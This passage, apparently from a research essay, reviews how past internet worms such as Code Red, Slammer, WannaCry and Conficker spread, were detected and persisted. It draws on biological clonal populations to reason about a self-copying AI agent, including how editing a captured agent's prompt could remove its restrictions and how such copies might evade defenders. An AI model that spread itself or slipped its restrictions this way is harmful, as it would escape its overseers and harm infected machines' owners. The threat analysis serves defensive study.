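| Witty, March 2004 | firewall products | one day | peaked after 45 minutes | at most 12,000 | no vulnerable machines left, then crashes caused by the worm |
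| Sasser, April 2004 | Windows security service | 17 days | days | no firm figure | patching, port filtering and cleaning |

The explanations given for how Code Red, Slammer and Witty were contained are based on measurements. Defenders took several steps against the other four worms over the same few days, so it is hard to say how much each step contributed.

### Running out of targets, and slower remedies

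An outbreak shrinks when βS/N falls below γ. Defenders want to achieve this by patching vulnerable machines, blocking the worm's traffic or cleaning infected machines faster. The Slammer and Witty outbreaks shrank because the worms had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Such outbreaks count as contained, even though the defenders failed to protect most of the machines at risk.

The worms' growth curves understate the effect of patching because they count infected machines and leave out those whose owners had already installed a patch. Microsoft and Internet Security Systems had released patches before all seven outbreaks. Without six months of patching, more machines would probably have been vulnerable to Slammer.

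Patching was slow once an outbreak had begun, though. From July 24, 2001, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 machines that Code Red had infected, every day for five weeks. In the last week of July, the share with the patch rose by only 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on August 1. The share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had returned. The cleaning rate of 2 percent a day in the earlier worked example is therefore slightly faster than the rate at which owners patched their machines that week.

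Patching rates also varied widely by country. By August 14, owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Some owners may not have known they had anything to patch. The number of active infected machines rose at around eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, although web servers normally run all night. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these machines were office desktops running a web server their users didn't know about.

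Port filtering is much faster, because one network operator can protect thousands of machines at once. How much legitimate traffic it disrupts depends on what else uses the port. Few people needed port 1434 for anything important, so blocking it stopped Slammer's traffic and almost nothing else. Code Red used port 80, which carries ordinary web traffic. Some internet providers blocked port 80 for a time, but blocking it on every network would have shut down the web. A filter at the edge of a network also does not stop copies that are already inside, as the university found with Sasser.

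Code Red and Slammer existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed them. An expert quoted by IT World Canada said Slammer was pretty easy to get rid of, because an administrator could restart the server, patch it or close the port. But a machine restarted without the patch was still vulnerable, and on July 19, 2001, Code Red infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

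The worms' own code helped contain them as much as some of these measures did. Code Red's author programmed it to stop on a set date, and Witty destroyed the machines it was running on. Defenders can't count on either in another outbreak, because although a fixed replicator can't correct its author's mistakes, another author may not make them.

### How signature matching works

People often say that signatures stopped these worms. Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, define a signature as a communication protocol, a port number and a fixed sequence of bytes. A filter treats traffic as part of the worm if it uses that protocol and port and contains that sequence. In the early 2000s, making and using a signature went roughly like this:

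1. Somebody notices strange traffic, and analysts capture a copy of the worm. They often do this with a honeypot, which is a vulnerable machine that they leave online on purpose and that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact.
2. The analysts take the code apart and look for a sequence of bytes that every copy contains.
3. They search ordinary traffic for the same sequence. If it turns up there, the filter would block legitimate messages, so they look for a longer or more unusual one.
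4. They publish the signature, and network operators load it into their filters.
5. Each filter puts the packets of a connection back in order, compares their contents with the signatures for that port, and blocks the connection if one matches.

Singh and colleagues say that analysts could take hours or even days to do their part of making a signature. Slammer infected 90 percent of its targets in ten minutes and Witty peaked in 45 minutes, so a signature made by hand could not have stopped either worm.

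Defenders had a much better chance against Code Red. Two analysts at the security company eEye analyzed the first version on the night of July 13, six days before the second version appeared. The two versions differed only in how they seeded their random-number generators, so a signature made from the rest of the code would have matched both. The second version still infected 359,000 machines, because a signature protects only the networks that have loaded it into a suitable filter, and in July 2001 too few had.

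Signatures therefore did not stop the growth of the three worms that CAIDA measured. They may have helped stop Blaster and Sasser, which spread for days, and they certainly helped with the work that followed. At the university in San Diego, for instance, network staff used them to track down infected machines. Such suppression matters, but it comes after the worm has infected most of the machines it will infect.

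A filter can also detect attempts to exploit a known flaw, whichever worm makes them. For Slammer, Singh and colleagues suggest matching any message to port 1434 of more than 100 bytes. Such a filter doesn't require a captured copy of the worm, so operators could have installed it before the outbreak, and it would still have worked if the worm's author had rewritten the rest of the code. Singh and colleagues caution that nobody knew how often such filters would block legitimate traffic. The filters also work only against flaws that defenders already know about.

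### Automatic signatures

A program might be able to make the signatures if analysts were too slow. According to Singh and colleagues, the simulations in Moore and colleagues' *Internet Quarantine* showed that defenders would need a signature within 60 minutes for a worm like Code Red, and in well under five minutes, possibly 60 seconds, for one like Slammer.

Singh and colleagues built EarlyBird, which detected worms using two consequences of their fixed code. Every copy of a worm sends some of the same bytes, and as the worm spreads, those bytes travel from many machines to many others. Ordinary traffic seldom has both properties. EarlyBird counted how often each short string of bytes appeared in passing traffic. Once a string had appeared three times within a minute, EarlyBird began recording which machines sent and received it. When the string had come from 30 sources and gone to 30 destinations,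 EarlyBird reported it as a signature, unless it was on a list of known harmless strings.

Lowering these thresholds speeds up detection but produces more false alarms. With a threshold of two sources and two destinations, EarlyBird found Slammer's signature within one second, but it also reported about a hundred times as many strings as it did with a threshold of 30, and most of them were probably harmless. With the threshold of 30, it took up to five seconds. In one ten-minute test at that threshold, five or six strings qualified, and two of them belonged to live worms. Another test, with a threshold of ten, produced eleven signatures. Three belonged to known worms, four probably came from other worms or from people scanning the network, and four were false alarms.

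Singh and colleagues ran EarlyBird for eight months on a part of the campus network with about 5,000 machines. It detected every worm that public security mailing lists reported in that time, including Sasser, for which it had a signature before the anti-virus companies did. Most of the false alarms came from standard phrases at the start of messages from mail and web programs, and these phrases are easy to add to the harmless list. Spam and popular files on BitTorrent caused others. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which many machines send pieces of the same file to many others, so its traffic resembles a worm's.

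At the start of an outbreak, EarlyBird would need longer than five seconds because it would have to wait for 30 sources to appear. In one of the test recordings, more than 3,000 machines were already sending Slammer packets, so it found 30 easily. Suppose that a sensor watches 65,536 addresses and that each infected machine tries 4,000 addresses a second, Slammer's early average. The thirtieth source would reach the sensor about 50 seconds after the worm's release, when around 70 machines were infected. At its early growth rate, the worm would then infect half of its targets in less than a minute and a half, and the signature would have to reach filters all over the internet in that time. This may be possible in principle, but Singh and colleagues had tested automatic blocking only on a small scale, on a laboratory switch, so their results show how quickly a machine could recognise a worm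 but provide little evidence about whether it could contain one.

They also point out that an attacker could trick an automatic blocking system into blocking somebody else's text by sending traffic that looked like a worm and contained that text.

Kim and Karp's system, Autograph, first flagged machines as suspicious if they had tried to contact several addresses where nothing answered. It split what those machines had sent into blocks and chose the block that appeared in the most connections as a signature. It then set those connections aside and repeated the process until its signatures covered nearly all the suspicious traffic. In a day of real web traffic from a research laboratory, some settings produced signatures that matched every known worm connection and no legitimate ones. However, Kim and Karp had made these signatures from the same day's traffic, and they don't claim that the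 same settings would work elsewhere.

Autograph, a system that produces worm signatures, was tested for speed against a simulated worm like Code Red. A typical monitor working alone needed more than 9,000 seconds to collect five examples of the worm, and by then the worm had infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. With 63 monitors in different networks, the fastest collected five examples in under 4,000 seconds, when fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected. When the monitors also shared lists of suspicious addresses, the time fell to about 1,500 seconds. In another test, which included real background traffic, Autograph produced a signature with no false alarms before the worm had reached 2 percent of its targets.

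That would have been soon enough to make a large difference to Code Red, if networks everywhere had received and used the signature. But Autograph would have missed Slammer and Witty, because it analysed only traffic between machines that had first set up a connection, and both worms spread by single packets that needed no reply. It would also have missed a worm that worked from a list of targets, since such a worm makes few of the failed connection attempts that Autograph looked for.

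### Code that rewrites itself

A polymorphic worm changes its bytes from one copy to the next while doing the same thing. A signature made from one long sequence in one copy may not match any other copy. A shorter sequence is more likely to appear in every copy, but also in legitimate traffic. Kim and Karp tested this with artificial traffic based on Code Red II, replacing nearly everything with random values and keeping only the parts the attack needed. Autograph could still find a signature when it looked for short sequences, at the risk of more false alarms. As far as they knew in 2004, nobody had yet seen a truly polymorphic worm on the internet.

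In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song proposed a way to detect polymorphic worms, which change their code from copy to copy. Such a worm can't change everything, because its message has to follow the rules of the program it attacks and contain the values that trigger the flaw. Each of these fixed pieces may be too short to serve as a signature, but there are usually several, and legitimate traffic rarely contains all of them. Their system therefore built signatures from several pieces, which produced few false alarms and missed few copies on a range of polymorphic worms.

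Defenders can still recognise a worm that changes its appearance but uses the same flaw, although it takes more work. Encryption is a more serious obstacle. Singh and colleagues warned that if a worm spread through a service that encrypts its connections, a filter in the network couldn't read the traffic, and they considered this problem fundamental.

### What would have happened if the worms had changed

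A worm's appearance and its method can change separately, and for these seven worms a change of method would have mattered far more. A Slammer that looked different in every copy would have infected the same machines in the same ten minutes, because nobody was using a signature against it. Patches and port filters would have worked just as well against it, since patches fix the flaw and filters block the port. The main difference would have come afterwards, when administrators were looking for infected machines.

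The first two versions of Code Red come close to an experiment on changing a worm's behaviour, because they differed only in how each copy started its random-number generator. The first version was nearly harmless, and the second infected 359,000 machines within a day. A person made the change, so by the definitions used here the second version was a new replicator. But the example shows that a small change may be enough to turn a failed outbreak into a very large one, and that a flaw in a replicator protects defenders only until someone or the replicator itself corrects it.

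Slammer's fixed behaviour exposed it, because its copies kept sending packets at full speed long after there was nothing left to infect. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that stopped sending packets after ten minutes could have stayed on more than 75,000 machines, that identifying the attack might then have taken hours or days, and that defenders might never have found many of the copies. If Slammer had used a port that everyone needed, filtering traffic to it might have done more harm than the worm. If Witty had not damaged the hard disks of the machines it infected, its copies would have kept running until somebody found and removed them.

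Switching to a second flaw would have had the largest effect. If the copies of Code Red had switched to a flaw in other software on the evening of July 19, 2001, the patch for the first flaw would not have stopped them, and the worm would already have had 359,000 machines to search from. At 11 attempts a second each, those machines would together have made about 4 million attempts a second, enough to try any given address about once every 18 minutes. Even if no newly infected machines had joined in, they would have reached some 63 percent of the machines with the new flaw in 18 minutes and 95 percent in under an hour. The original outbreak, which had to grow from a few machines, took most of a day. So even slow or partial containment makes a later change of method less dangerous, because it leaves fewer copies running to use it.

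Nimda had several ways of spreading prepared in advance, so defenders had to close each one, and more machines were probably vulnerable to it. The expert quoted by IT World Canada expected a worm with several ways of spreading to bring down more of the internet than Slammer had, but only briefly, because people would react quickly. That prediction is reasonable if the worm's methods are fixed, as Nimda's were, but a frozen-weight replicator might find new ones after people have reacted.

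Shannon and Moore had a similar worry in 2004, but about human operators rather than software that could reason. They considered botnets (networks of hijacked machines under remote control) a more serious threat than worms because botnet operators could change what their machines did at any time, while every worm up to then had carried a single payload.

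## The harm fixed-code worms did first and the infections that stayed

Most of the worms of 2001 to 2004 carried nothing designed to destroy data, but cleaning up after them was expensive. The 19 research universities in one survey spent an average of about $300,000 each, over five weeks, recovering from Blaster and its variants. In 2017 two outbreaks of file-encrypting software exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and did far more damage. Copies of some worms keep attacking other machines for years after the outbreak has stopped growing.

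### WannaCry and the health service

WannaCry encrypted the files on each machine it infected and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin. It began spreading on the morning of May 12, 2017, and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Microsoft had released a patch in March. NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, had asked hospitals on March 17 and April 28 to install it.

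The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England. It locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection, but some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and others couldn't get records from an infected trust nearby. A count of infected machines would miss the disruption at these 46. The National Audit Office gives an estimate of 19,494 cancelled appointments. At least 139 patients lost an urgent referral for suspected cancer, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

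The NHS had not worked out what all this cost. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) cites an estimate of £19 million, but the government's later total, which included computer support and repairs, was £92 million.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, and nobody had installed the available patch on them. Some MRI scanners had the obsolete Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and failed them all, but it had no power to make them improve. People patched much faster once the outbreak had frightened them. By Sunday evening, two days after it began, 44 percent of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches, whereas in late July 2001 the owners of machines infected with Code Red patched 1.5 percent of them a day.

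By then WannaCry had already stopped encrypting most new machines, because of a check in its own code. Each copy first tried to contact an internet domain that nobody had registered. It shut down if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to spread and encrypt files. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) is a first-hand account by Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who used MalwareTech as a pen name. He registered thousands of such domains a year to count infected machines. That afternoon he ran a captured copy, saw the unregistered domain and registered it as a matter of routine. An employee then told him, wrongly, that he had set off the encryption, and he learned only in the evening that he had stopped the outbreak.

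Hutchins thought the check was a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malicious software in a sandbox, an isolated test machine that may answer every request as though the domain existed, so an answer from an unregistered domain suggests a sandbox. Necurs, another malicious program, tested for this with five random domains, but WannaCry's author put the same domain in every copy, so a single registration stopped all the copies that could reach it. That effect was lucky, but Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that researchers commonly registered domains like this and that somebody was bound to register this one.

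It offered no protection on networks without internet access. *Ransomware* (2022) describes how somebody later connected an infected device to the isolated internal network of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The copies there couldn't reach the domain, so they spread freely.

### NotPetya and the $10 billion estimate

NotPetya appeared on June 27, 2017, fifteen weeks after the patch. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes an attack shortly after WannaCry that used the same underlying mechanisms and mainly hit Ukraine, which fits NotPetya. The attack started from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a company's network, NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to spread to patched machines, so one unpatched machine could expose many patched ones. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

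A White House assessment estimated that it caused more than $10 billion in damage. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure to Wired in 2018. The White House did not publish its calculation, so outsiders can't check what it counted. Six large companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion. The remainder would have to come from many other victims and from lost business that companies never reported. That is possible, but only about $2.3 billion is well supported. Even that is a lot of damage for a program that spread for a few days through a flaw with a published fix.

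### Blaster a year later

Researchers tracked Blaster's decline by monitoring about 16 million addresses that no machine used. In the busiest 24 hours of August 2003, they saw about 106,000 infected addresses. The hourly count began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak's start, then halved about every 12 hours. At that rate, 106,000 infected machines would have fallen to one in a little over eight days. But the decline stopped after about four days, and a year later the same monitor was still detecting up to 4,100 infected addresses a day.

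The simple epidemic model's constant cleaning rate describes this poorly. Owners who notice an infection and know what to do clean their machines in the first few days, which leaves the machines whose owners don't notice or don't know what to do. In January 2004 Microsoft released a tool that removed Blaster and installed the patch. Millions of people downloaded it, but the monitor's count barely changed. Microsoft said the tool had helped clean 8 million computers, far more than the monitor had ever detected, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the gap. The monitor's count is probably a better guide to how the infection changed over time than to its true size.

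Blaster persisted partly because cleaning was slow, but it was also still infecting new machines. The researchers grouped addresses into blocks of 256 to allow for home computers that change address, and found that 73 percent of the blocks with an infection in 2004 had shown none during the outbreak. Reinstalled software is one likely source of the new infections. Someone who restores Windows from an old disc puts an unpatched machine online, and Blaster may infect it before it gets the patches.

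eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005. It found few on machines with the latest major update to Windows XP, which had an improved firewall that was switched on by default. Those owners were safer without having had to make any decision about Blaster.

### Conficker after six years

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. To get instructions from its creators, each copy generated a list of 250 internet domains every day and tried to reach them. Early in 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking those domains and directing the traffic to a sinkhole, a server that records which infected machines try to make contact. This cut the creators off from most of the copies, and they eventually abandoned the worm. The copies kept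 spreading, but from then on Conficker was effectively a fixed replicator, and the sinkhole kept a record of it for years.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) compared 62 countries using the records from February 2009 to September 2014. Counting all the addresses would have exaggerated infection in places like Germany, where a home connection typically gets a new address every day. They therefore took the average number of distinct addresses per hour and divided it by the country's number of broadband subscribers. They also removed sudden drops, most of which came from sinkhole failures. They fitted a two-part curve to each country's figures, with growth that levels off followed by a fall by a constant percentage.

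Infections peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch and more than a year and a half after the worm's last known update. They then fell by 0.9 percent a week in the median country, or 37 percent a year. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, it would take about thirty years for a million infected machines to fall to one.

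A fall of 0.9 percent a week is about 0.13 percent a day, while the earlier worked example assumed that defenders clean 2 percent of infected machines a day. Owners must have been cleaning more than 0.13 percent a day, because the measured decline is the number of machines cleaned minus the number newly infected. Conficker could return to a cleaned machine through a weak password or an infected USB stick, and some companies had serious trouble with reinfection.

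Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to deal with such infections. The centres collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers so they could warn their customers, and helped those customers clean up. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker. If the centres had made no difference, a gap in clean-up rates at least as large as the one measured would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.54).

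With so few centres to compare, this test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff in Germany also said much of the country's response to Conficker had come before its centre opened. Providers may have ignored the infections because the sinkhole had made Conficker look harmless. Asghari and colleagues think that would have been a mistake, since a machine that still has Conficker is open to other attacks. They found that about 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. The overlap was 6 percent when they compared the two sets of addresses day by day.

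Software piracy and a country's general level of computer development explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their software. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

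### Mozi and the supply of old devices

Computers wear out, so a remnant confined to neglected machines would eventually disappear with them. It can last much longer if people keep connecting new vulnerable machines, as the arrival term in the epidemic model predicts.

Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, seems to be surviving in this way. It appeared in 2019. Each infected device stores the program and passes it on, so there is no central server to shut down. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update meant to remove it. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen measured what was left in 2025. They set up addresses that accepted any connection and recorded the attack that followed, and they queried infected devices to find others. They found about 12,500 infected devices a day on average, within the range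 of 10,000 to 20,000 that earlier studies had reported. Five versions were circulating, and no new ones appeared during the study. All relied on old flaws, the most recent from 2022.

Although the total held steady, half of the infections lasted less than ten and a half hours, so thousands of devices must have been catching Mozi every day, probably including many that had had it before. In September 2025 infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and one internet provider there went from 4 infected addresses to 1,014. The program hadn't changed, and the researchers ruled out that devices had simply changed address. They suspect that people had connected old or discontinued devices. If so, a replicator that never changes can start growing again years after its suppression because people connect more devices that it can infect.

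Mohammed and colleagues found that 83 devices, 0.02 percent of the network, stayed active throughout the measurements, and that 71 percent of the other devices had listed at least one of them as a contact. Removing those 83 might break up the network that infected devices use to find one another.

### New versions made by people

People altered most of these programs, which could not alter themselves. Conficker's developers released a second version on December 29, 2008, less than two months after the first. It could also infect machines through USB sticks and weak passwords, and it spread faster. In March 2009 defenders made two small mistakes in blocking domains, which let the developers install a third version on part of the botnet. This version generated 50,000 domains a day instead of 250, which made blocking them all much harder, and it could pass updates directly between infected machines.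 In April another update began selling fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. Much of the harm from Conficker therefore came from changes its developers made after defenders had responded.

Mirai took over household devices, many of which still had their default passwords. Mohammed and colleagues put its peak at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. One of its creators published the source code in 2016, and other people used it to build their own botnets, so Mirai's spread soon stopped depending on its creators. Researchers have followed these variants over six years and studied how they compete for the same limited set of devices.

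People altered WannaCry without its source code. Two days after the outbreak, *WannaCry New Variants Detected*, by the researcher msuiche, described two altered versions. One checked a different domain, which msuiche registered, and the other had no check. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a third domain, which Check Point staff registered. Hutchins had warned that nothing prevented somebody from removing the check and trying again.

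Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* examines the altered versions using data from Sophos, the security company where he worked. Sophos software blocked 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on customers' machines in the last three months of 2018. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, and only 40 attempts used the original. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for nearly all the attempts. In all 2,725, the check no longer worked and the part that encrypted files was broken. Somebody had disabled the check by editing the finished program directly instead of rebuilding it from source code, which suggests that WannaCry's creators were not responsible. The most common file, used in 29 percent of the attempts, was the same version without a check that researchers had found two days after the outbreak.

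The edits had produced a version that spread better and did less harm. No domain could stop it, and because it encrypted nothing, owners had little reason to notice it. It also gave some accidental protection, because a working copy of WannaCry skips any machine that already has a broken one. Nobody needed to plan this, because among many altered files, the ones that spread without attracting attention became common.

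The original had not died out, though. One of the people running the domain said it had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. Copies that reach the domain shut down before attacking anyone, so Sophos, which counted attacks, would hardly ever have seen them. Defenders now had to keep the domain online indefinitely.

### Fixed code and the people who can edit it

The code in these cases was fixed only between human edits, which often came quickly. The second version of Code Red appeared a week after the first, and altered versions of Blaster and WannaCry appeared in about two days. Each altered version counts as a new replicator, so the argument that a fixed replicator loses in a closed pool applies to each one separately but doesn't limit how many there will be.

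Human edits also don't depend on how many copies are running. Faster cleaning lowers the chance that a running copy finds a way past the defence, but it does little to prevent a human edit, because a person needs only one captured file and can work on it for as long as they like.

The danger of an edited worm depends partly on what the edit changes. Every altered WannaCry that Sophos blocked used the same Windows flaw, so the March 2017 patch worked against all of them. The altered versions also had to spread from scratch, because WannaCry could not update copies that were already running, and by then many of the machines they might have infected were patched. Conficker's second version was more serious because it added new ways to get into machines, and the third because Conficker's creators could install it on machines they had already infected. A replicator that accepts no updates is therefore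 safer in this respect, even though anyone can still edit a captured copy and release it.

An AI replicator would probably be easier to alter than WannaCry was. Whoever edited WannaCry had to work out which part of a compiled program to change. Much of what an AI agent does depends on its prompt and scaffold, which anyone who captures a full copy can read and edit. Retraining the weights would take more hardware and skill, but someone could swap in a newer model instead. A stranger might therefore make an agent adaptable even if its designers had blocked every kind of adaptation, perhaps by removing a single restriction. This could still happen after every infected machine had been cleaned, because copies would remain in researchers' collections and with anyone else who had saved them.

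## What clonal populations in biology show about lack of variation

People could edit the internet worms, so the worms' history can't show how long a population lasts when nobody changes it. Biology has longer records, in which some clonal populations collapsed within a few years of exposure to a new disease, while one has lasted for thousands of years and spread to most of the world.

A clonal population can either suffer from a disease or cause it. Identical potato plants suffer when an evolving mould attacks them. A virus that hardly changes causes disease, but immune systems learn to recognise it, with or without a vaccine.

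A fixed replicator is more like the virus. It moves from machine to machine, defenders learn to recognise it, and a patch protects a machine much as a vaccine protects a person. But each person's immune system has to learn separately, whereas defenders can copy one signature to every network that will use it. On the other hand, someone who recovers from measles is normally immune for life, while a machine that its owner cleans but does not patch is as vulnerable as before.

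In the comparison with potatoes, the replicator's copies are the crop and the defenders are the mould. The most important similarity is that the target stays the same while the attacker improves. One difference is that mould feeds on the plants, so each success produces more mould, whereas cleaning a machine doesn't produce more defenders. Another is that defenders can work out what to try next, whereas mould depends on chance mutations.

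A replicator can also resemble the mould rather than the crop, because computers that all run the same software are like a field of one variety. Evidence that mixed crops suffer less disease is therefore partly evidence that varied software would slow a replicator down. This is different from the claim that varied copies of the replicator would be harder to suppress.

### Potatoes, bananas and rice

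Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all the plants of one variety are clones. By the 1840s, much of Ireland's poor population lived mainly on a high-yielding variety called the Lumper. Late blight, a disease caused by a mould-like organism, reached Ireland in 1845, destroying part of that year's crop and most of the next. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and at least a million emigrated.

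Uniformity explains less of the Irish famine than people often claim. Blight also ruined crops in Belgium and the Netherlands, since hardly any potato then grown in Europe had useful resistance, and the number of deaths in Ireland depended heavily on poverty and the British government's response. DNA from dried nineteenth-century leaves suggests that the blight was also uniform, a single clonal lineage that stayed common for decades. It did not need to adapt to destroy the clonal potato crop, because it could already infect nearly every potato it reached.

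Bananas better illustrate how long a clone can last against a disease it can't resist. Commercial bananas have no seeds, so growers propagate them from offshoots, and until the 1950s the export trade relied on a single clone, Gros Michel. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease had been spreading through Latin American plantations since about 1900. Nobody could get the fungus out of the soil, so the fruit companies cleared new land and planted more Gros Michel there. This kept the clone in commercial use for roughly half a century, much as a supply of new vulnerable machines can keep a replicator going. The companies eventually switched to Cavendish, a clone that the fungus couldn't harm.

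Cavendish now makes up nearly all exported bananas, and another strain of the fungus, Tropical Race 4, kills it. That strain damaged plantations in Southeast Asia from the 1990s and reached Colombia in 2019 and later Peru and Venezuela. Like Cavendish, it seems to be close to a single clone.

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports a large trial of mixing rice varieties in Yunnan, China. Farmers working with the researchers planted mixtures in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999, with some single-variety plots as controls. When susceptible varieties grew among resistant ones, rice blast, a fungal disease, was 94 percent less severe on them and they yielded 89 percent more than when grown alone. According to Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, the farmers interplanted resistant hybrids with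 glutinous rice, which is prized locally but catches blast easily.

The 94 percent applies to the susceptible plants, not the whole field. ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, adds that the glutinous plants are taller and may have caught more light in the mixtures, which would raise their yield even if they were no healthier. It also mentions that some combinations of varieties didn't control blast. A mixture helps only if some of the plants can resist the disease that infects the field. By the same reasoning, using two operating systems doesn't protect against a replicator that exploits a flaw in a component they share.

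### Nematodes that could not keep up

Field trials can't easily separate the effects of an enemy that evolves from those of one that is merely dangerous. In *Running with the Red Queen* (2011), Morran, Schmidt and colleagues separated them in the laboratory, using the nematode *C. elegans*. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis, which proposes that sexual reproduction persists, despite its disadvantages, because it helps populations keep up with constantly changing parasites.

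Morran and colleagues used nematode populations that could only fertilise themselves, populations that could only reproduce by mating with males, and ordinary populations that could do either. Self-fertilising nematodes are not strictly clones, but each line loses its variation over time and can't combine its useful mutations with those of another line. The researchers used a chemical to give five populations of each kind new mutations, then kept them under three conditions for up to thirty generations. Some never met a pathogen. Some repeatedly met the original form of *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill a nematode within a day. The rest met a version of the bacterium that could evolve, and the researchers passed on only bacteria from nematodes that had died within 24 hours, so it became better at killing.

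All five self-fertilising populations that faced the evolving bacterium died out within twenty generations. After ten generations, the death rate in those that remained had more than tripled. No self-fertilising population died out against the unchanging bacterium, and the populations that could mate survived in every condition tested.

The ordinary populations could change how often they mated. Against both versions of the bacterium, the share of reproduction that involved mating rose from 20 percent to over 70 percent in eight generations. It then fell back to the usual level where the bacterium stayed the same, but remained high where the bacterium evolved.

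In this experiment, lack of variation was fatal only when the bacterium kept adapting. Defenders who issue one signature and then move on to other work resemble the unchanging bacterium, and copies that survive this first response may keep surviving. Something like this happened with Conficker, whose remaining copies declined very slowly once it no longer looked dangerous.

The selection in this experiment was unusually harsh, though. Morran and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which mostly self-fertilising nematodes faced an evolving pathogen for 48 generations without becoming significantly more resistant or mating more often. A less deadly pathogen may partly explain this. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) point out in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing* that theory predicts the Red Queen effect only for highly virulent parasites. Defenders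 who improve their methods but clean few machines might therefore fail to eliminate even a self-copying agent that cannot adapt.

### How much uniformity costs on average

Disease tends to do better in uniform populations, which biologists call the monoculture effect. *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems* (Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King, 2019) pooled 67 measurements from 23 studies outside agriculture. It found the effect in field studies but not in laboratory ones, and for microscopic parasites but not for larger ones.

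Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, put the average gap in parasitism between uniform and diverse populations at 0.353 standard deviations, or about a third of the usual spread among populations of the same kind. This is a moderate effect, far smaller than the total collapse that the potato famine brings to mind.

Gibson and Nguyen's analysis covers 102 studies, including crops. In experiments, diversity cut disease by about half in crops and by about a fifth in other hosts (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 31 percent). Crops may gain more because breeders often base a variety's resistance on a single gene, so a parasite that gets past it can infect every plant, and because people can choose varieties that complement one another. In 22 studies of wild populations, the correlation between diversity and parasitism was practically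 zero (−0.03). One possible reason is that parasites in the wild attack the most common types of host, which would make some heavily infected populations more diverse.

The average also depends on how specialised the parasite is. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity-Uncertainty Model*, reanalysed 211 comparisons from both projects, excluding plants. The overall effect was −0.29 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.57 to −0.02). The effect was statistically significant for parasites that infect a single host species but not for those that infect several, and the difference between the two groups was also significant. Paplauskas acknowledges that host range is only a rough proxy for how closely a parasite matches particular genes.

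Signatures are extremely specialised, so defenders who rely on them should gain a lot when the copies they face are identical. Defenders gain much less from this uniformity when they use a general measure, such as a firewall that refuses all unexpected connections, because it works about equally well whether or not the copies are alike.

Uniformity also makes the outcome harder to predict. When a single strain of parasite meets a population of identical hosts, either it can infect them and nearly all are at risk, or it can't and no outbreak follows. Gibson and Nguyen describe an experiment by Ganz and Ebert in which host diversity reduced parasitism only when the parasites were diverse too. Paplauskas's model likewise predicts very variable outcomes when both sides are uniform, although the data show only a trend in that direction. If this carries over to AI agents, a fixed replicator released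 among near-identical machines would tend either to fail at once or to infect almost all of them, so the average of past outbreaks would be a poor guide to the next one.

### Smallpox, influenza and measles

Smallpox is the best example of people eradicating a pathogen that changed little. Its genome changed slowly, and one kind of vaccine protected against both the severe and milder forms of the virus everywhere. Health workers could use a batch made in another country, and nobody had to update the vaccine each year.

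Even so, 181 years passed between Edward Jenner's first vaccination in 1796 and the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. The final campaign also depended on features of the disease unrelated to the virus's uniformity. The virus infected only humans, and almost every case produced an obvious rash. Patients rarely infected others before they felt ill, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. A self-copying agent running quietly on a machine would show no such obvious sign. Eradication also didn't remove every copy of the virus, as two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still store samples.

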